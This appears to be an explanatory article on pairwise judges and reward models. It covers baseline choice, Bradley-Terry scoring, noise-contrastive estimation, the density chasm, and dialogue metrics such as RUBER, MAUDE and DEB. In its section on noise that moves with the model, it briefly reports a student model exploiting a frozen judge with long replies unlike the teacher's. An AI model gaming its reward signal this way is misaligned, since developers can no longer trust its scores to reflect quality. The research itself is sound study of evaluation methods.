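# Reference baselines for pairwise judges of AI output

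## Pairwise judges and what their scores are measured against

A pairwise judge is a model that takes a prompt and two outputs and returns which output is better, or by how much. Developers use them to rank language models on leaderboards, to pick the best of several drafts, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that shifts a model towards outputs with higher scores. Psychologists have measured preferences by paired comparison since the 1920s, and the statistical model behind most of today's judges dates from 1952.

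A newer approach is to have a language model do the comparing. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested this on chatbot answers and found that strong language models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. Some of that agreement is due to chance. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) ran 21 judges on the MT-Bench comparisons and found that a raw agreement of 85% corresponded to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

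However accurate it is, a pairwise judge only rates one output relative to another. A policy is any system that produces outputs for prompts, and the baseline (also called the anchor or the reference model) is the fixed policy that every tested model is compared against. The usual summary is the win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the tested model's output to the baseline's, with ties counted as half. A win rate of 92% means very little unless the reader knows which baseline was used.

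### Two forms of judge

The reward model is the older form of pairwise judge. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, paid labellers ranked between four and nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. Nine ranked outputs yield 36 ordered pairs. The researchers then removed the final layer of a six-billion-parameter language model, which turns its internal state into words, and trained the model to return a single number that is higher for the output people preferred. The model scores each output separately, and the scores are then subtracted to compare outputs. The order in which the outputs arrive therefore cannot affect the verdict, and the model can never prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

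The other form reads both outputs together. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges, makes the same distinction between the two forms. An evaluator can prompt a general language model with the question, the two answers and an instruction to choose, or fine-tune a model for the job. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes prompts that give the judge two options, three options including a tie, or four options that divide ties into "both good" and "both bad".

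A recent variant, the typed decision model, returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested eight of these models in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. The models were about as accurate as language-model judges from the same year, which cost 37 times as much at the median. However, the typed decision models were more easily swayed by some irrelevant cues, such as the order of the answers or a claim that most people prefer one of them.

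### Why compare at all

The alternative to pairwise comparison is to grade each output alone, say from 1 to 10. Evaluators who avoid grading usually complain that the grades bunch together. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark on generating hypotheses, uses comparison because absolute scores suffer from compression and ceiling effects. Gu and colleagues cite evidence that language models and people agree more when both compare outputs than when both grade them. Grades also drift when the evaluator changes the judge or rewords the prompt, and they make it hard to separate two similar models (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, 2026).

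In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times and also grade every answer separately. The grades averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, yet the judges still picked winners, and on average 13.6% of the repeats went against the majority verdict. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can create an apparent difference between nearly equal answers. That may be right, but the grades may also have been compressed, since scores so close to the top of the scale leave little room for a real difference to show. The study was small, its judges were not recent, and it deliberately used closely matched answers. Even so, it is right that a judge's choice of winner does not show how much better that answer is.

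People are no steadier. The labellers who supplied the InstructGPT comparisons agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

### Three roles of a reference

The word "reference" turns up in three places in an evaluation, and a different text can fill each.

One is the judge's training. A judge learns from pairs, and each pair contains a worse output, the bad example. It may be a random negative, which is a reply that belongs to some other prompt, or a hard negative, which resembles a good reply and is wrong in substance. A judge that has only ever seen random negatives has had no reason to learn about anything subtler than relevance. (What it does learn comes close to a density ratio, that is, how much more likely a text is under one policy than under another.)

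A reference is also used in testing, where it is the opponent of the tested policy. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) write the win rate as an explicit function of the opponent, $W(\rho)$, which is the chance that an output of the tested policy beats an output drawn from the policy $\rho$. The notation shows that changing the opponent changes the quantity being measured, while a larger sample only changes how precisely it is estimated.

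The last type of baseline is the reference answer, which the judge uses as a standard but does not score. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), judges mark a single student's solution against a reference answer and a marking scheme. The Arena-Hard judge instead compares two outputs after being prompted to write its own answer, as *JudgeBench* describes.

The worse outputs in a judge's training pairs and the baseline outputs in the evaluation sometimes come from the same source. For InstructGPT, models trained only on human demonstrations produced most of the outputs used to train the reward model, and the largest of these models was also the baseline for evaluating the finished models. In other evaluations the two differ greatly, so the judge has to make distinctions it wasn't trained to make.

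Opponents themselves come in several strengths:

- A **random baseline** produces text with no connection to the prompt, for instance a reply taken from another conversation.
- A **weak baseline** is a working model near the bottom of the group under test.
- A **mid-strength baseline** sits near the middle of that group.
- A **strong baseline** sits at or near the top.
- A **human baseline** is text that people wrote, from hired labellers to experienced professionals.

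Weak, middling and strong describe a baseline's position within a group of models, so the right label can change when the group does. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that if the evaluated models are all strong, the best baseline has to be stronger too. They also note that evaluators tend to choose baselines at the extremes, since a very weak model looks like a natural floor and a very strong one like a gold standard. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* is an early exception, with a baseline chosen because its performance was "near the middle of the pack". The label "human" is different because it identifies who wrote the text but not how good the text is.

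### The Bradley-Terry model and its missing zero

Nearly all of this work turns comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every output $y$ for a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and sets the chance that output $A$ beats output $B$ to

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 0.5 gives 62.2%, a gap of 2 gives 88.1%, and a gap of 6 gives 99.75%. The same formula works for whole models, using one score per model instead of one per output.

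To train a reward model, developers choose the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded preferences most likely. For a set of pairs in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, that means minimising

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The loss is 0.69 for a pair that the model scores equally. If the model ranks the pair correctly, the loss drops to 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.0025 at a gap of 6. A gap of 2 in the wrong direction gives a loss of 2.13. The gradient pushing the two scores apart has magnitude $\sigma(-\text{gap})$, which falls from 0.5 at a gap of 0 to 0.0025 at a gap of 6. So easy pairs have almost no effect on training soon after the model learns to rank them.

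*When Distance Distracts* (2025) shows that the size of an update also depends on how far apart the two outputs are in the model's internal representation. Two similar outputs therefore produce only a weak correction, even when the model ranks them in the wrong order.

Both formulas depend only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) stress in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that the constant can even differ between prompts, since replacing $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y) + C(x)$ leaves the fit to the data unchanged. More data does not determine the constant. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that with enough comparisons the estimated reward converges to the true one, but only up to an additive constant.

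Researchers therefore have to choose a zero point, and every score is relative to it. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the scores of all items sum to zero, so the zero point is the average of the pool. The InstructGPT researchers shifted their reward model so that the labellers' demonstrations had a mean score of 0. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) does the same with human-written summaries, following an earlier project on summarisation. Wang and colleagues set zero at the score of a canned refusal for harmlessness, and at the 85th percentile of their starting model's output scores for helpfulness.

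The choice does no harm when people only rank outputs, but it matters when they read a score's distance from zero as an amount of quality. Wang and colleagues consider two outputs, one that beats a reference output 99% of the time and another that beats it 99.9% of the time. If the reference is already good, a reader would hardly be able to tell the two apart. But their scores differ by 2.3, and at one common setting, reinforcement learning on the raw scores makes the better output about ten times more likely relative to the other. Transforming the scores to flatten the scale above the reference reduces that factor to 1.01.

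### Every pair, or one baseline

The thorough way to rank a group of models is to compare every pair on every prompt. With $M$ models, there are $M(M-1)/2$ pairs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did this for 22 models on 750 prompts, which took 173,250 comparisons per judge. With a single baseline, they needed 16,500. Adding a 23rd model would require another 16,500 comparisons in the full tournament but only 750 in the baseline design, so a leaderboard that takes new entries every week has a reason to prefer the baseline.

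As a compromise, *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compares a handful of reference models with each other to calibrate the scale, then compares each new model with every reference model but not with other new models. The number of comparisons still grows in proportion to the number of new models, and no model's result depends on just one opponent.

With a single baseline, two tested models are never compared directly. Their order can be inferred only if verdicts are transitive, meaning that if A beats the baseline and the baseline beats B, then A beats B. Judges violate transitivity on individual prompts, but the violations may be milder than they sound. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six language models judge school texts and student essays and found essentially no true cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Most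 violations were chains of near-ties, in which the judge could not separate A from B or B from C but could separate A from C.

### Two models, three baselines

Even when transitivity holds perfectly, how much a comparison can reveal depends on the baseline. If two models have Bradley-Terry scores of 2.0 and 2.5, the better one wins 62.2% of their direct matches. Each model can instead be compared with a baseline that scores midway between them, at 0, or at −4, where the output is close to random.

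| Baseline's score | Win rate of the model at 2.0 | Win rate of the model at 2.5 | Difference (points) | Prompts needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 43.8% | 56.2% | 12.4 | about 250 |
| 0 | 88.1% | 92.4% | 4.3 | about 730 |
| −4 | 99.75% | 99.85% | 0.1 | about 33,000 |

The last column is the number of prompts that would tell the two models apart with independent samples, a two-sided 5% test and 80% power. In other words, the test sounds a false alarm in 5% of cases when the models are equal, and detects a difference of this size in 80% of cases. For win rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ the number is

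$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

As the baseline gets weaker, both win rates climb towards 100%, and the noise in each verdict and the difference between the win rates both shrink. Less noise lowers the required number, but the smaller difference raises it by more because the formula squares that difference. The required number grows roughly as $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is a typical win rate. Once the models win nearly every comparison, each further point of distance from the baseline multiplies the number by about 2.7. A baseline far stronger than both models raises the number in the same way, as both win rates fall towards 0%.

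On 1,000 prompts against the near-random baseline, the weaker model would lose two or three comparisons and the stronger model one or two. This is saturation, where nearly all comparisons go the same way and the scores no longer separate the models. With so few losses, a few misread prompts could reverse the models' ranking. Separating the models by comparing them directly would take only about 130 prompts.

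Real evaluations usually give both models the same prompts, so a paired test can use fewer prompts than an unpaired one. But prompts on which both models get the same verdict don't help any test tell the models apart, so the baseline's informativeness, meaning the share of prompts with differing verdicts, matters a great deal.

Brocai and Becker argue that pairs far apart in quality are better evidence about a judge than close pairs are. Under the Bradley-Terry model a close pair is nearly a coin flip, so an inconsistent verdict there is expected and counts little against the judge, while a wrong verdict on a distant pair is strong evidence that the judge is faulty. In their data, a judge's consistency on the most distant quarter of pairs correlated strongly with how well it reproduced the human ranking (rank correlation 0.90), while consistency on the closest quarter was only weakly correlated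 with it (0.25). Distant pairs are still a poor way to separate two models that are both far from the same opponent. Brocai and Becker were asking a different question, which judge to trust, and they had every judge compare texts across the whole range.

### Two biases

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an output because of its place in the prompt. Length bias, which many papers call verbosity bias, is the tendency to favour the longer output regardless of its quality.

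Position bias and length bias have both faded in the best recent judges. Swapping the two answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for the 2026 language models that Lukassen and colleagues tested, compared with 37 and 21 for two models from the 2024 generation. The newer models even marked down a better answer when it was padded. The improvement is uneven. Norman and colleagues measured position bias in 21 judges as the distance between 50% and the first position's share of wins, and it ranged from 0.2 to 19.2 percentage points. They found almost no link between length and verdict in any of the judges.

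The choice of baseline affects how much position bias and length bias change the score. Position bias mostly affects close pairs. On the school texts, one of the judges that Brocai and Becker tested kept its verdict after a swap in 96% of the most distant pairs but only 57% of the closest. A mid-strength baseline requires the fewest prompts, but it produces more close pairs, so running each comparison in both orders matters most there. Length bias depends on whether the tested model writes more than its opponent, so a terse baseline gives wordy models an advantage.

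The model at 2.5 wins 56.2%, 92.4% or 99.85% of its comparisons with the same output, depending on the baseline. These figures, like the rest of the arithmetic above, assume that one scale runs from random text to the best model and that the judge measures the same quality all along it. But a judge might use topic to tell a competent answer from a random one, and accuracy to compare two competent answers. Another judge might manage only the first task, and the win rates it produces against a near-random baseline would look much the same. A high score against such a baseline may therefore reflect only how much the output differs from the baseline rather than its quality.

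## What a classifier learns when its bad examples are noise

Noise-contrastive estimation fits a statistical model to data by training a classifier to tell the data from artificial noise. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010) introduced it in *Noise-contrastive estimation* for models whose probabilities do not add up to one. Maximum likelihood, the standard approach, requires the sum of those probabilities, which often takes too much computation to find. Noise-contrastive estimation is also the simplest case of a judge trained on random bad examples, so we can work out exactly what the classifier learns and how that depends on the noise.

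### The score is a density ratio

Suppose the good samples come from a distribution $P$ with density $p$, and the noise from a distribution $Q$ with density $q$, half of each. The classifier gives every sample $x$ a score $s$, and $\sigma(s)$ is its estimate of the chance that $x$ is good. Under the usual logistic loss, the samples at $x$ contribute an amount proportional to

$$-\,p(x)\log\sigma(s) \;-\; q(x)\log\big(1-\sigma(s)\big).$$

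Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives $p(x)\,(1-\sigma(s)) = q(x)\,\sigma(s)$. The best estimate is therefore $\sigma(s) = p(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, and the best score is the log density ratio

$$s^*(x) = \log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Pairs lead to the same score. If a classifier sees one good sample and one noise sample in random order, the chance that $A$ is the good one is

$$\frac{p(A)\,q(B)}{p(A)\,q(B)+q(A)\,p(B)} = \sigma\big(s^*(A)-s^*(B)\big),$$

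which is the Bradley-Terry formula with the log density ratio as the score. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (2018) proves that this ranking form converges on the right answer even with a single bad example for each good one. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) prove the language-model version in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*. Their judge learns to tell a strong teacher model's replies from those of a smaller student, and its ideal score is the log density ratio of teacher to student, plus a constant that can differ between prompts.

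In *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012) call the ratio a "relative description" of the data. They choose noise with a known density $q$, so they can add $\log q(x)$ back to the score and recover $\log p(x)$. Users of a judge skip this step and read the score itself as quality, even though it still depends on $q$.

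A small example from Ma and colleagues shows how much this can matter. Replies to some prompt come in two kinds, A and B, and the teacher writes A 80% of the time. If the student writes A 20% of the time, the ideal judge scores A above B by $\log 16$, or 2.77. If older student replies join the bad examples and raise the share of A to 35%, the gap drops to 2.01. If we extend the example so that 95% of the bad examples are A, the gap becomes −1.56 and the judge scores B higher, although the teacher still writes A four times as often as B.

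The noise also has to cover the data. Gutmann and Hyvärinen give an example where the data are all positive numbers and the noise is all negative. The sign alone separates the two, so the classifier can succeed without learning anything about the shape of the data.

### Easy tasks and the density chasm

Let $P$ be a normal distribution with mean $m$ and $Q$ a normal distribution with mean 0, both with variance 1. The log density ratio is

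$$-\frac{(x-m)^2}{2}+\frac{x^2}{2} = mx-\frac{m^2}{2}.$$

The log ratio crosses zero at $x=m/2$, so the best classifier calls everything above that point good. Its accuracy is $\Phi(m/2)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The average log ratio over the good samples is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats, and here it equals $m^2/2$.

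| Mean of the good samples | Best score | Accuracy | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x-0.5$ | 69% | 0.5 |
| 4 | $4x-8$ | 97.7% | 8 |
| 8 | $8x-32$ | 99.997% | 32 |

A classifier can be highly accurate without having learned the density ratio. At $m=8$, a classifier with the score $2x-8$ has only a quarter of the correct slope, but its threshold is correct, so it has the same accuracy as the correct classifier, 99.997%. Its loss is about 0.0024, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip and a minimum of about 0.0001, so little loss remains to drive further learning. Yet its estimate of the density ratio at $x=8$ is about 3,000, while the true ratio is about 80 trillion.

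Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) named this failure the density chasm in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. In their experiments it appeared above roughly 20 nats, which in the example above corresponds to a mean of 6.3 and an accuracy of 99.92%. To isolate the cause, they trained a classifier to separate a very narrow normal distribution from a broad one. The classifier had the right mathematical form and only one parameter, which they set by grid search, so neither a poor model nor poor optimisation could explain the error. With 10,000 samples the estimate was still far off, and multiplying the sample size brought only small, steady improvements. The chasm remains the common explanation for hard cases. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (2026) cites it along with formal results that a confident bound on the KL divergence needs exponentially many samples.

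In the normal example with $m=8$, a training set of 10,000 good samples and 10,000 noise samples contains on average only 0.6 samples on the wrong side of the threshold. If some threshold separates the set perfectly, a steeper slope always lowers the loss, so the data do not determine the slope.

Infinite data would not fully solve the problem. In *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation*, Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) study the same pair of normal distributions and train the classifier on the exact loss. They prove that the lowest loss shrinks roughly as $\exp(-m^2/8)$, a factor of 0.0003 at $m=8$ and 0.000000015 at $m=12$. The gradient near the right answer also becomes exponentially small, so gradient descent with standard step sizes needs exponentially many steps to reach it. When they rescaled every gradient to the same length, the number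 of steps for this example became manageable. For a wider family of distributions, they got a similar guarantee by also replacing the logarithmic loss with an exponential one.

In *Contrastive Divergence Learning Is a Time Reversal Adversarial Game*, Omer and Michaeli (2020) describe a classifier that sees a photograph next to a copy with noise added. It can pick the smoother image every time, so training stops before it has learned much about what photographs look like. Training on pairs stalls in the same way, because easy pairs barely change the scores.

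### A judge that learns fluency

The photograph case suggests what a judge of text might do. Suppose each output has two numerical features, fluency and correctness. Within each group of outputs, the features are uncorrelated and normally distributed with variance 1. Random text has mean (0, 0), a weak model's outputs have mean (5, 0) and a strong model's have mean (5, 1), so the strong model differs from the weak one only in correctness.

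For two such groups, the log density ratio is a weighted sum of the features minus a constant, and the weights are the differences between the group means. A judge trained on strong versus random outputs has weights (5, 1), and one trained on strong versus weak outputs has weights (0, 1). The table shows how both judges score a fluent wrong output at (6, 0) and a correct one at (5, 3). It omits the constants because they cancel when a judge compares two outputs.

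| Bad examples in training | Weights | Score of the fluent wrong output | Score of the correct output | Strong beats random | Strong beats weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | (5, 1) | 30 | 28 | 99.98% | 55.5% |
| Weak model's outputs | (0, 1) | 0 | 3 | 76.0% | 76.0% |

The judge trained against random text scores the wrong answer 30 and the correct one 28, even with a perfect estimate of its density ratio. The wrong answer is more fluent, so it is less likely to be random text. Both judges give correctness a weight of 1, but in the one trained against random text, one point of fluency offsets five points of correctness.

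Testing against random text would not expose the problem. A judge that ignored correctness would pick the strong output in 99.980% of strong-versus-random pairs, and the ideal judge would do so in 99.984%. Detecting that difference would take about 1.2 million test pairs per judge, at a 5% significance level and 80% power. The same small difference is the only training signal for correctness, so a real judge trained on a finite sample with a nearly flat loss may learn even less about correctness than the ideal weights suggest.

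Training only against the weak model causes a different problem. The second judge gives fluency no weight and mistakes random text for the strong model's work in 24% of pairs. Using half weak-model output and half random text as the bad examples solves both problems in this example, if the judge can learn a score that is not a simple weighted sum. The ideal judge then scores the correct output at 3.2, the fluent wrong one at 0.2 and typical random text at −12.3, including constants.

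### Estimating the ratio better, or changing it

Some remedies for the density chasm estimate the same ratio more accurately, while others change the noise and therefore the ratio. The difference matters for judges because a more accurate estimate would not improve the strong-versus-random judge described above.

Bridging distributions are a remedy of the first kind. Rhodes and colleagues build a chain of intermediate datasets between the data and the noise, train a classifier on each neighbouring pair, and multiply the estimated ratios. In the normal example with $m=8$, the chain could have means of 0, 1, 2, through 8. Each classifier would then be right 69% of the time, and the eight log ratios would add up to $8x-32$, the correct log ratio. On their narrow-versus-broad problem, the chain did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000.

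They also modelled handwritten digits, measuring the fit in bits per dimension, where lower is better. With simple Gaussian noise, a single classifier produced a model that scored 2.01 by one estimate, no better than the noise itself, while the chain reached 1.35. The chain's advantage nearly disappeared when the noise came from a neural network already trained to imitate the digits. The single classifier then reached 1.10 and the chain 1.09.

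Bridging has drawbacks. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) objects that the method needs a separate network for each step, and that part of the chasm remains if there are few steps. Later methods use a continuous path, which, according to *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026), eases the chasm but requires computationally intensive numerical integration. Other recent approaches, according to *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026), add auxiliary distributions or map both sets of samples into shared features. Bridging also uses classifiers on samples unlike those they were trained on. A sample at $x=8$ needs a ratio from every classifier in the chain, including the one trained only on samples around 0 and 1. Rhodes and colleagues did not find this harmful in their experiments, though they thought it deserved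 more study.

A chain from random text through the weak model to the strong one would have weights (5, 0) on the first step and (0, 1) on the second. These sum to (5, 1), so the fluent wrong answer still wins. To judge correctness, a developer would have to keep only the last step. Rescaling the gradients has the same limitation. So does the method in *"Noisier" Noise Contrastive Estimation is (Almost) Maximum Likelihood* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which gives the noise more weight in the loss so that the gradient approaches that of maximum likelihood.

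Noise closer to the data changes what the classifier has to learn. Gutmann and Hyvärinen warned in 2012 that noise too different from the data makes the task too easy, and they recommended noise that resembles the data in some respect, such as its covariance. But a partial resemblance may not be enough. In *Pitfalls of Gaussians as a noise distribution in NCE*, Lee, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2023) match the noise to the data in mean and covariance, and prove that the estimation error can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. In their construction, each coordinate of the data differs only slightly from the noise, but the differences accumulate, and at 1,000 coordinates the two distributions overlap by about 0.01% at most. Better optimisation cannot fix this, because the samples carry too little information. Many small differences of style across a long text could make a judge's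 task easy in much the same way, although text is not a list of independent coordinates.

### Noise that moves with the model

A fixed source of noise becomes easier to recognise as the classifier improves. Omer and Michaeli show that contrastive divergence, an older training method, avoids this by generating its bad examples from the current model. In the ideal case, every pair then keeps a weight of exactly one half in the gradient.

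Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to language models in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. A judge learns to score replies from the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, above a student's, and the student trains to raise its own score. When the researchers froze the judge, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps, with replies of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like the teacher's. A judge that kept training on the student's latest replies stayed stable for thousands of steps. If a seven-billion-parameter student did not first imitate the teacher's replies, its final score fell from 50.8 to 49.7, which Chi and colleagues attribute to the judge telling the two apart too easily at the start.

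A judge trained only on the student's latest replies can forget faults that the student might show again. Ma and colleagues therefore drew half of the judge's comparisons from a pool of slightly older replies. With the same amount of computation for the judge, the students' results improved by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points on average over training with only new replies. The judge's accuracy dipped below chance once instead of six times. These gains are modest, but they fit the theory, in which the choice of bad examples helps define the reward.

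Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen (2022) show in *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* that the best noise, meaning the noise that gives the smallest error for a fixed total number of samples, can have a different distribution from the data. To estimate the variance of a normal distribution, the best normal noise has 3.84 times the variance of the data. To estimate the mean, the best noise is shifted to one side of the data. An even split between data and noise is generally not optimal either. In the cases they could solve exactly, the best noise falls where the data are common and where their density changes fastest with the unknown parameter.

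These results cover simple distributions with one unknown, so the 3.84 can't be used directly to train a judge. The principle seems to apply more widely: bad examples are most useful when they differ from good ones in the property the developer wants to measure. If they don't differ at all, the density ratio is 1 everywhere, and a judge trained only to identify the source has nothing to learn.

### Source labels and preference labels

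Noise-contrastive estimation labels each sample by its source, but most reward models learn from a different kind of label. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the same pairwise loss but fits it to people's choices. The rejected reply can come from the same policy as the chosen one, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, or from an earlier version of it. A person can still say which of two replies from one model is correct, even though both have the same source label.

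Human labels can correct the fluency judge even if its training pairs stay the same. Suppose people care only about correctness. In the example above, 24% of the strong outputs are less correct than the random text they are paired with. People would choose the random text in those pairs, whereas labeling by source always marks the strong output as better. These disagreements are the evidence that fluency should have no weight. With enough of them, the judge's scores converge on what people value, whatever mixture of outputs the developer used, provided that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the pairs cover the relevant range.

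The choice of pairs still matters in practice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that a score from pooled comparisons depends partly on how the developer sampled the pairs, the assumed model of the labels, and the loss. Random text is also rarely more correct than a strong model's answer. If people prefer the strong answer in nearly every pair, their labels nearly always match the source labels and add almost no information.

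The mathematics of noise applies most directly when no person compares the outputs. Examples include the distillation judges above, POLAR (a reward model built on a density ratio between policies), and dialogue metrics trained on real and random replies.

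## Dialogue metrics trained against random replies

In the mid-2010s, chatbot researchers had no good automatic way to score a reply. They borrowed from machine translation measures such as BLEU, which count the words a reply shares with one a person wrote. These work badly in conversation, because one remark can have many good replies with no words in common. ADEM, an early neural metric, learned to predict human ratings instead, but it needed a large set of rated replies to train on.

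Between 2017 and 2022, several groups trained dialogue metrics without human ratings, by teaching a model to tell the real reply in a conversation from a reply taken at random from another conversation. Other researchers then tested these metrics on bad replies that were harder to detect, compared their scores with human ratings, and used the scores as rewards. These metrics are therefore the clearest test of what a judge learns from random replies.

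### RUBER

In *RUBER* (2017), Tao, Mou and colleagues combined two scores. One, the referenced score, compares the chatbot's reply with the reply a person gave. Each word has a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each position in the list, the method takes the largest and smallest values among the words of a reply, then joins these values into one vector for the whole reply. The score is the cosine of the angle between the chatbot's vector and the person's.

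The unreferenced score ignores the person's reply and measures how well the chatbot's reply suits the remark before it, the query. A recurrent neural network turns the query and the reply into vectors, and a smaller network turns those into a number between 0 and 1. To train it, Tao and colleagues took each query $q$ with its real reply $r$, drew another reply $r^-$ at random from the training set, and minimised

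$$J = \max\{0,\; \Delta - s_U(q,r) + s_U(q,r^-)\}.$$

Here $s_U$ is the score and $\Delta$ is a fixed margin. The loss is zero once the real reply outscores the random one by at least $\Delta$, and positive otherwise. Pairs that meet this margin therefore have no effect on training, whereas they would still have a small effect under a reward model's logistic loss.

The method needs no human labels because the conversations already record which reply $r$ someone wrote to each $q$. Tao and colleagues could therefore train on about 1.45 million examples from Douban, a Chinese website. They then rescaled both scores to between 0 and 1 and combined them, for instance by averaging.

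Nine volunteers rated replies from two chatbots as bad, borderline or good. One chatbot retrieved existing replies and the other generated new ones. The averaged score correlated with the ratings at 0.46 for the first chatbot and 0.45 for the second, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The volunteers' average correlation with one another was only slightly higher, at 0.49 and 0.47. The unreferenced score alone reached 0.43 and 0.41, so the part trained on random replies accounted for most of the averaged score's correlation.

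### What each kind of bad example teaches

A person wrote the random reply too, so it is usually grammatical and sensible, and differs from the real reply mainly in topic. By the density-ratio argument, the ideal score is how much more likely a reply is in this conversation than in conversations generally, which is closer to relevance than to quality.

Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) used this property in *USR*. They expected their classifier to score stock replies that fit almost any conversation at about 0.5, because such replies appear among both the real and the random replies, and to score specific, relevant replies higher. To cover fluency, they combined the classifier with a language model that measures how predictable a reply's words are.

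Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation*, tested how the bad examples used in training affect a judge. They trained their metric, MAUDE, with noise-contrastive estimation on PersonaChat, a dataset of conversations between people playing assigned characters. Some of the bad examples were semantic negatives, meaning fluent text from the wrong conversation: random replies, paraphrases of them, and replies a small model had generated for other conversations. The rest were syntactic negatives, which are real replies with words dropped, shuffled or repeated. The table gives MAUDE's average scores after training on each kind alone and on both.

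| Reply | Semantic negatives only | Syntactic negatives only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real reply | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Random reply from another conversation | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Real reply with words dropped | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Real reply with words shuffled | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Real reply with words repeated | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The version trained on semantic negatives scored replies with missing words only slightly lower than intact ones. A simpler judge in the same experiment scored them higher than the intact replies, 0.80 to 0.75. Relevance barely affected the scores from the version trained on syntactic negatives, which gave random replies 0.97 and real ones 0.99.

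Training MAUDE on both kinds helped, but a random reply, which a person had written for a different conversation, still averaged 0.62. The small model's replies to the right conversation averaged only 0.60. This may be because MAUDE's training data included the small model's text only as bad examples.

### DailyDialog++ and hard negatives

Random replies are also an easy test. In *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) built a harder one, DailyDialog++, from DailyDialog, a dataset of everyday conversations. DailyDialog++ has five relevant replies for each context (the conversation up to the reply), and Sai and colleagues sampled five random ones. For 11,429 of the 19,071 contexts, annotators also wrote five hard negatives, which use words from the context, or related words, but make no sense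 as replies. In one conversation, a speaker calls push-ups a piece of cake, and a hard negative offers some cake before the gym.

Sai and colleagues also introduced a judge, DEB. They further trained BERT, a language model from Google, on hundreds of millions of Reddit exchanges, with an equal number of random replies as bad examples, and then fine-tuned it on DailyDialog++. An older judge, BERT+DNN, puts a small neural network on top of an unchanged BERT. Each cell in the table below gives the judge's accuracy at telling relevant replies from random ones, followed by its accuracy at telling them from hard negatives, where guessing would score 50% on either task.

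| Judge | Trained on random replies | Trained on hard negatives | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT+DNN | 74.67% / 60.14% | 60.49% / 87.67% | 73.87% / 86.61% |
| RUBER, unreferenced part | 78.18% / 64.96% | 70.82% / 76.50% | 75.11% / 83.88% |
| DEB | 88.29% / 66.75% | 86.24% / 82.04% | 88.67% / 92.65% |

The figure of 66.75% makes DEB look better than it was, because half of the replies in that test were relevant and DEB accepted 88% of those. It rejected only 45.6% of the hard negatives, which annotators had written to be wrong. It also accepted 69% of relevant replies after Sai and colleagues had jumbled the words in them. This fits the MAUDE result, since random replies don't have jumbled words.

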